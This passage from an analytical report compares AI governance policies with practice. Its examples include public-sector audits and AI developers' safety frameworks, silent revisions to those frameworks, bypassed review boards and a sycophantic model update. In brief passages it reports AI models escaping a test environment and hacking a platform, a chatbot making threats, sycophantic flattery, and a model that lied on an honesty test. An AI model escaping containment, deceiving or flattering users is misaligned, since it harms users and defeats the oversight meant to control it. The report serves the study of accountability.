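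These mistakes barely affected the outcome, because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 available points, or about 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for any single criterion at this stage. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, system security (93 points) and controls against bias (10 points) and still reached 407.

The evaluators seem to have done their work properly and recorded the problems. The scoring scheme was at fault, which makes this a clear example of means-ends decoupling. An ethics committee that saw only the final list would have correctly concluded that every product on it had passed an evaluation by medical professionals.

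The test may even have made the products look better than they were. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Nobody watched, so a vendor could have run a recording through its product several times and submitted the best result.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give security, accuracy and bias more weight. It argued that the points should be considered together with the mandatory requirements, which vendors had to meet before they were scored. But at that stage, vendors simply declared that they complied. The argument would be good if the agency had checked the requirements thoroughly, because extra points for accuracy hardly matter once every product has passed a strict accuracy test.

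The auditors did not find that any patient had been harmed. Doctors had guidelines telling them to check the notes, and many probably noticed the wrong drug in them. But the scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked, so there is no record of how often they did.

### A ministry and its own rule

The same audit describes a much clearer breach. Ontario's Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement wrote the province's AI Directive, which tells public bodies to choose systems that vendors have trained and tested on representative data. The ministry also bought the Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to confirm people's identities before they use online government services.

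The vendor supplied two test reports. The first, from 2022, stated that its group of 214 people was "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians. The second, from 2023, described a test of whether the system could detect someone using a fake image, but the test included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry challenged neither report. When the auditors examined the project, it had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after the launch.

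A test on 214 people can easily miss a serious problem. If a minority made up 5% of the testers, it would have about 11 members. If the system wrongly rejected one in ten people from that minority, there would still be a 31% chance that all 11 got through and the report showed no problem.

In this case there was a written rule, and the ministry had evidence that it had not been followed, but the project went ahead. The auditors do not explain why, and auditors can usually establish what an organisation failed to do more easily than what its staff were thinking. Officials may have skimmed the reports, had no one who could judge a sample, or understood the problem and not wanted to reopen the purchase.

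The audit may have improved the testing. The ministry replied that it had since introduced the service in phases, with tests on diverse users and an in-person alternative. The auditors have not verified this and plan to follow up within two years.

### Systems older than the rules

Several reviews found that organisations applied new rules to new projects and left existing systems alone. One firm that ASIC reviewed had started requiring staff to consider telling customers about AI. When ASIC asked about a model that was already affecting people's insurance claims, the firm answered, "It wasn't in our process then; it is now".

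In August 2024, 74% of the AI models in use at Australia's tax office lacked a completed data ethics assessment, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). The figure covers models that the tax office had built itself. It had 43 of these in use in May, so about 32 would have lacked a completed assessment in August if the total had not changed. The auditors called the tax office's arrangements "partly effective", according to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy website. The percentage does not show how many of the assessments were half finished, or whether completing them would have changed a model.

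Since September 2024, Queensland has required its public bodies to assess the ethical risks of each AI system they use. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) judged this policy well designed. But a year after it took effect, the transport department had not done a full ethical risk assessment of either of the two systems the auditors examined. These were a network of roadside cameras that detect drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts, and QChat, a chatbot for government staff.

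In its reply to the Queensland Audit Office, the department pointed out that both systems predated the policy. This partly excuses the department, because although the policy covered systems already in use, the guidance for its standard assessment did not say whether to apply the assessment to older systems.

The cameras had strong safeguards even without an ethical assessment. In 2024, the AI made about 208 million assessments and passed 2.7 million of them to human reviewers at the vendor. State officials then checked each possible offence again before issuing a fine. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports 114,000 fines, or roughly one for every 24 assessments that people reviewed. The department also set accuracy targets in the vendor's contract, ran weekly audits and held quarterly performance reviews. Judging the cameras only by the missing ethical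 assessment would greatly underestimate these controls, though one might still have raised something new, such as whether the cameras made more mistakes with some drivers than others.

With QChat, the missing assessment was one of several gaps. About 3,000 of the department's staff had used the tool by June 2025. A security assessment in August 2024 had recommended an AI policy, staff training and a procedure for privacy breaches, but the department had not put all of these in place. It also had access to a dashboard showing how staff used QChat but did not use it to look for misuse.

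The neighbouring state of New South Wales has a similar problem with older projects. The NSW Audit Office's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers AI governance at ten agencies. Some had not completed assessments under the state's AI framework. Agencies do not have to apply the framework retrospectively, but current guidance tells them to use it throughout a system's life. Cyber Daily reports that auditors separately found incomplete risk ratings for AI at Revenue NSW, which handles fines and debts, even though the agency had stated a low appetite for ethical risk.

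All ten agencies kept a register of their AI systems, but four of them listed only systems that staff had assessed under the framework. An executive who checked one of those four registers would not be able to tell whether any system had missed its assessment.

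## How AI developers' published safety frameworks compare with their conduct

Unlike regulators and public auditors, outsiders cannot demand an AI company's internal documents, so they have to compare its conduct with what it publishes. The developers of the most capable models publish more than most AI companies. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them issued safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

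A framework usually combines a threshold, a test and a required response. Suppose a developer publishes a framework in advance that sets its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer tests each new model on 20 simulated networks. If the model breaks into three or more, the developer must not release it until outside experts have tried and failed to get round its safeguards.

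When a developer publishes its safety framework, outsiders can compare it with a model's system card, in which the developer reports the model's tests and safeguards, to see whether the developer did what it promised. They can also compare successive versions of the framework, which would expose a change like the electricity supplier's lowered pass mark. Both comparisons rely on documents the developer wrote, so neither will reveal a failed test that the developer left out.

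### How firmly the frameworks bind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, and three of the researchers had helped to write the risk management proposal behind it. But a developer whose framework matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most developers could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already published.

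Many of the promises in these frameworks are too vague to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" pausing keeps its promise whether it pauses or only considers it, and arguably even if it does neither. Outsiders therefore can't show that the company broke its promise, and an internal safety committee can't use the promise to delay a launch.

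Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks often did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. OpenAI's group may have to be consulted, but it has no secure right to decide.

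Some developers also judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But when every developer uses this standard, the level of risk they accept can rise with each release. If each developer may release a model that adds up to 10% to the existing risk, five releases by different companies could raise the risk by 61% without any company exceeding its limit.

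### Releases that put the rules to the test

A few frameworks contain rules precise enough to check against a release. In August 2025, xAI published a framework in which it pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay for the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it chats.

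The exception might have been defensible if xAI had written it into the framework beforehand. Because the company stated it only when a model was over the limit, outsiders cannot tell whether it was the real reason for the release or an excuse. By June 2026, xAI had replaced the numerical limit with a general test of whether risks are acceptable, so outsiders can no longer check a MASK score against it. The company did not publish an explanation for the change.

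Google's safety framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then said that it had done additional ones and found the model safe to launch. If it did, Google may have kept its promise to test, but users could not have known that from what it had published at launch.

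The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards this rating required against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Gallagher adds that OpenAI had acknowledged having no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators found the wording clear, but no independent body existed to settle the dispute before the launch.

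All three disputes are about whether a rule applied, which is harder to resolve than whether somebody ran a test. A company that interprets its own framework can reach the most convenient reading every time and still honestly believe it has complied. Its interpretation would be much more persuasive if it wrote it down before seeing the test results.

In 2023, leading AI companies began signing eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 signatories on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so some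 that scored zero may have protected their weights without disclosing it.

### Measuring silent changes

Comparing a company's conduct only with its current framework misses any promise it has already dropped. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of the change between framework versions companies disclose to readers. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and the accompanying changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. Seven developers had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

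A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the duty is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. Rewording alone does not count. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

AI developers do not always make it clear in their changelogs that they have loosened a safety commitment. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and states this plainly in its changelog. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the reviews will be less frequent. OpenAI once promised to "continue to enable external research and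 government access", but later kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this change.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Vague mentions count as silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

Suppose a developer revises a framework of 20 commitments. It leaves 12 unchanged, weakens or removes six, strengthens two and adds two, making ten material changes. Its changelog clearly identifies four of these changes, mentions three vaguely and omits three. The strict rate, which includes both vague mentions and omissions, is six out of ten, or 60%. The lenient rate, which includes only omissions, is three out of ten, or 30%. Zhu also calculates the share of changes to existing commitments that weaken or remove them, which here is six out of eight, or 75%.

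Companies published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs of framework versions. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which the companies clearly identified 140, mentioned 134 vaguely and omitted 118. The omission rate was therefore 64% if vague mentions count as omissions and 30% if they don't. The other four pairs were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of those revisions.

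Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 commitments, and including these additions in the total lowers the share to 48%. Zhu's count of weakenings includes changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those changes, the 75% falls to 70%.

None of these percentages reflects how much a commitment matters. A company that drops a promise to pause and adds three promises to publish reports has more commitments than before, but may be much freer to release a dangerous model. The figures are good evidence that companies loosen existing promises more often than they tighten them, but they cannot show that the frameworks as a whole have become weaker.

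### Why the changelogs leave things out

Zhu used the results to compare two of the explanations for gaps between policy and practice. If structural secrecy were the cause, staff writing changelogs would record only the changes they had in mind, because nobody sees the whole revision, and they should miss improvements as often as retreats. If decoupling were the cause, changes that reflect badly on the company should be harder to find.

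On the strict reading, companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs, though some pairs had only two or four strengthenings. Zhu concludes that the many vague, theme-by-theme descriptions fit structural secrecy, while the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling. Zhu does not infer intent, because changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about what is new.

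The difference nearly disappears on the lenient reading, which counts only complete omissions. Companies omitted 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be chance. They were instead more likely to mention a weakening without making clear that it was one, as Microsoft did with its "update cadence". That looks more like tactful writing than concealment, but it still misleads readers who rely on the changelog.

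The result also concerns only documents, so it can show that a company describes its framework more favorably than the text warrants, but not that engineers skipped a test. Evidence of decoupling in the usual sense, where practice departs from written policy, would have to come from inside the company, or at least from system cards.

AI models did much of the coding. Anthropic's Claude assisted with the first pass over all 710 commitments, repeated it three times, and recoded 249 disputed cases without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models checked a sample of 50. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disagreements, and no other person coded independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, the distinction used to calculate the strict rate. The models come from one of the companies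 under study, but the weakening share is still 67% without Anthropic's revisions.

After rechecking, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified omissions as vague mentions. The 30% therefore depends heavily on how generously one reads a changelog. The strict rate is steadier, so the best-supported conclusion is that a company's own account usually leaves readers unable to say exactly what changed.

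A redline, which is a copy of the framework with every edit marked, made changes clearer, while longer written accounts helped little. Anthropic published a redline when it revised its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1. It showed all five material changes, two of which were unclear in the company's two written summaries. Because a redline doesn't show which edits matter, Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

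### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has published redlines for five of the seven revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision. Of the 60 that affected existing commitments, 56 weakened them. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about the revision but did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes and omitted 27 of them.

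Anthropic was open about the most important change to its policy. The first version committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. The second version softened this by allowing interim measures, a change the changelog did not mention. Version 2.2 still contained a firm rule about security. It said that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the stricter ASL-3 protections, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

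Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise that depends on competitors' progress. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead. It would rarely have clear evidence of one in a close race, when the pressure to cut testing is greatest.

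In its announcement, Anthropic said that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that some risks needed action by the whole industry. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for every developer. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two companies face the same problem when both would prefer to test but each would lose sales by testing alone.

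Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave a different reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If a positive test result would stop a company's main product for months, everyone who designs, runs or interprets that test has a reason to hope for a negative one. A milder response could lead to more honest testing. But Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by handing the testing to outsiders while keeping the pause, so the argument is at least as good a reason to change who judges the results as it is to drop the promise.

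The new version also requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, and the *AI Safety Index* credits the company with external reviews of those reports and third-party checks on whether it follows its procedures. The index's reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade among the nine companies.

The index's reviewers sharply criticized Anthropic for retreating from its pledge to pause. One wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index recommends that the company reverse it. According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, which the reviewers call a "moving goalpost". WBUR reported the criticism in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

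Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Reviewers who think such risks are remote might grade the same frameworks more generously. The institute also relied largely on public documents and had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, which anyone can confirm by comparing the old and new texts.

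Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would stop funding a company whose safety promises reduced their returns. Anthropic's revision fits that prediction, but it is one case, and investors might also pull back from a company whose model caused a disaster.

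### A law that enforces the company's own rules

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

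SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their safety frameworks say, so a developer that commits to an exact pass mark takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding measures for them. If that is right, Anthropic's most detailed promises are in the document the law does not enforce. This resembles Edelman's account of employers whose own procedures came to define what the law required of them.

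The fine is also small for companies this large. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. A company might care far more about the publicity, or about being sued by customers who had relied on its promises, than about the fine.

A requirement to justify changes is weaker than a requirement to list them. "We updated our testing to reflect experience" could count as a justification without revealing that a company now tests half as often. Zhu found a strict silent revision rate of 60% for the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after. These are too few pairs to show that the law made silent revisions more common, but the rates show no sign of improvement.

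OpenAI published its own document for the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. Its risk tiers cover four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in every category and assigning it a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier.

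In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this promise three times, with the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). None of the system cards for these releases gave a tier in any of the four categories. The omission was most serious for loss of control, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet.

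OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. Before releasing the models, it had assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". In August it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

The reply explains why OpenAI has two frameworks but not why the tiers are missing. OpenAI presented the newer framework as its public document for specific legal obligations, including California's. A cyber rating under the older Preparedness Framework may be a fair substitute for a cyber tier. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, so it has no rating that could substitute for a loss-of-control tier.

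OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately and left them out of the system cards, in which case the safety work happened and the dispute is about disclosure. If it never assigned them, it skipped a step it had promised to take before deciding on safeguards. Dated internal records would show which happened, and California's attorney general is better placed than a non-profit to obtain them.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The lawsuit does not prove that OpenAI left a promised step out of three releases, because it is only an allegation, and misleading the public is a different claim from omitting that step.

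Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law after the company's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that finds voluntary restraint expensive has good reason to want its competitors bound too, but it can sincerely support a stricter law and still fail to follow the current one.

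### Learning or retreat

Companies can reasonably reply that a careful organisation should revise its framework. The first thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist. Some tests turned out to measure the wrong thing, and some safeguards were impractical. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes as a critic of detailed legal standards, argues that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write the best standards into law. A company that could never loosen a rule might also write only rules it was certain to meet.

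One of Anthropic's changes shows how hard it can be to judge a single revision. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or when six months of further refinement had accumulated. Version 3.0 instead requires a risk report every three to six months. Zhu codes this as a weakening because the requirement is no longer tied to a jump in capability. The new schedule may produce assessments more often when progress is slow, but if a company makes two such jumps within three months, it might not require a prompt assessment after each, as the old rule would have.

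Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, which is harder to explain as learning. If the early rules were simply inaccurate, some should have been too lax and others too strict, and corrections should have gone both ways. Companies may have been too ambitious at first, which would explain part of this, but outsiders would still have relied on promises the companies could not keep. Revisions also don't have to mostly weaken commitments. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, only 38% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them.

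If a company finds that a test gave false alarms, or that a different safeguard stopped more attacks, it has a reason to change a rule even if it has no competitors. Anthropic changed its promise mainly because it had concluded that pausing alone was unrealistic, not because it had found an inadequately protected model to be less dangerous than it had thought. It had learned something about its own position in the market, but the change was still a retreat for the people the promise was meant to protect.

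The timing of a policy change would also help explain why it was made. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels of risk, which is better than changing a rule after a model fails a test. But a company can tell well in advance that reaching a threshold will be expensive, so an early change does not rule out commercial motives. Dated records of how staff expected the next model to score, and of who asked for the change, would reveal much more than the publication date.

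A developer could also check its releases against its old rules for a year after each revision and publish the results, even though the old rules would no longer be binding. If it released six models in that year and the old rules would have allowed all six, the revision would have made no practical difference so far. If the old rules would have stopped two, readers could look at those two releases and judge whether the new safeguards were good enough to justify the change.

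## Release decisions in which internal review was bypassed, rushed or overruled

Outsiders can compare a developer's framework with its releases and find a missing step, but they can seldom tell who decided to leave it out. They know more about a handful of decisions because employees spoke to reporters, a company published its own review, or an internal document became public. The five best documented date from 2022 to 2025, and in each, someone was responsible for reviewing the product or the rules for it.

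### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft and OpenAI share a Deployment Safety Board, which reviews OpenAI's most capable models. Microsoft (2023) wrote in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit that the companies established the board's processes in 2021. A model that crosses agreed capability thresholds triggers a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a Microsoft product such as Bing.

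In 2022, Microsoft tested an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without that review. The missing approval became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who had heard about it secondhand, described it to Roose (2024) of the *New York Times*. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the product more widely.

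Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied the story. He said that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product before its release in early 2023. After the article appeared, Shaw said that further research had found "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of GPT-4. (A flight is a live experiment on some of a product's users.) He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but said that it had given approval later. The copy of the article in the NZ Herald predates the correction, so it still presents the denial alongside the former employee's second-hand account, which was right on the main point.

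Microsoft has not made clear who authorised the test, how many people saw the model's answers, or what the board considered when it gave its late approval. It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 caused the strange behaviour. Fortune (2023) found a complaint dated 23 November 2022 from a user in India about a chatbot called Sydney, but Microsoft had also tested a chat feature of that name in India with earlier models.

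The wider launch in February 2023 also went badly, with the chatbot soon producing threats and declarations of love. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing it too early, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *The Tribune*.

Microsoft wrote in its summit document that the companies had used their review process for several models, "including GPT-4". That was true of the later launch, but readers could not tell from it that an earlier test had gone ahead without review.

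The missed review may have a fairly innocent explanation. Search companies constantly test changes on small groups of users, and a Bing engineer might not have thought of a small test as a deployment. Or the team might have known about the board and not wanted to wait. Shaw needed to do further research, which suggests that Microsoft had no record at hand that matched live experiments to the board's approvals.

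OpenAI's directors, who are separate from the Deployment Safety Board, were also poorly informed. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises later *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes an independent director who learned of the India test from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended without mentioning the test. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, then a director, said Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked. OpenAI replied that an independent review had found that safety concerns were not the reason the directors fired Altman in 2023. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Toner's claim that the information was wrong.

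### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

A dispute about the same board came up in May 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati, the company's former technology chief, said in recorded testimony that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the Deployment Safety Board's review. The earlier reporting summarised by Windows Central concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. Altman had reportedly told Murati that the legal team considered a review unnecessary, but OpenAI's lead counsel contradicted this.

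*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

Musk's lawyer contended at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was a paid expert for Musk's side, and his testimony assumed that the lawyer's account was true.

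Both Musk and Murati now have interests in competing AI companies. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that Musk could benefit if the lawsuit hindered OpenAI. Murati's testimony deserves more weight than the lawyer's claim because she was directly involved and had supported Altman's return after the directors fired him, so hostility alone is unlikely to explain her testimony.

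If Murati is right, Altman could bypass the Deployment Safety Board without overruling it, just by telling a colleague that the lawyers saw no need to ask it. The power to decide which products need review therefore matters almost as much as the power to approve them. A company could keep its reviewers from being bypassed this way by sending them a short notice of every planned release and letting them choose which ones to examine.

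### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI's testers were short of time in the spring of 2024. The company had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was the first big model it put through the new tests. The Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of the results before advising the company's leaders.

OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* article republished by the Sun Journal. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

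A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the newspaper a milder account, saying that the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. In April, it had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

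OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. It also promised to allow more time in future.

Both sides agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because under the fallback plan OpenAI expected to launch one version or the other either way. The plan also gives some reason to think that the tests mattered, because the company could have acted on a bad result without delaying the launch, losing only the newer version's improvements.

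The plan would have been less useful if the results were unclear. Suppose a tester saw one worrying answer and needed two more weeks to find out whether it was a fluke. The leaders might not have thought that alarming enough to switch versions, and an advisory group with a day or two to read the scorecard would have struggled to persuade them.

A short test can also miss rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 500 attempts, testers who make 300 attempts have a 45% chance of seeing at least one. With 600 attempts, the chance rises to 70%. A larger team could make all 600 attempts in the same time, so a tight schedule doesn't necessarily make a test poor, but someone still needs time to analyze the unexpected results.

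Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. In August, three months after the launch, OpenAI published the model's system card, which rated the overall risk as "medium", low enough for release under the framework. Nobody has shown that the hurried tests missed a catastrophic danger, and the newspaper did not identify a written rule that OpenAI broke. The complaint is that the company set the launch date first and then fitted the tests to it. The economic explanation would predict this when the people who gain from a launch also control the timetable.

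### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT strikingly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest published account of a disputed release, and it explains how the update came to be released.

An update had to go through several checks at OpenAI. Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics and coding. Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and a few sensitive subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one.

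The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The electricity supplier's chatbot similarly lost its hand-overs through four small changes whose combined effect nobody assessed.

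The *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that a candidate version known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The company's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off.

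OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though its test results were good. It launched the update on 24 and 25 April, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". Users complained at once about absurd flattery, and OpenAI found that the model could also reinforce anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

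OpenAI and its employees differ over how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Overriding a specific warning about sycophancy, which OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged, is much harder to excuse than overriding a vague feeling of unease. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts.

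OpenAI also rolled back only to the March version, which it described as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

A/B tests are poorly suited to finding serious but rare harms. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about seven people in a test of 10,000, and if the new version harmed all seven while pleasing most of the others, its average score would still rise. Among 800 million weekly users, the same share is 560,000 people. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but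 HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot be the main cause of them.

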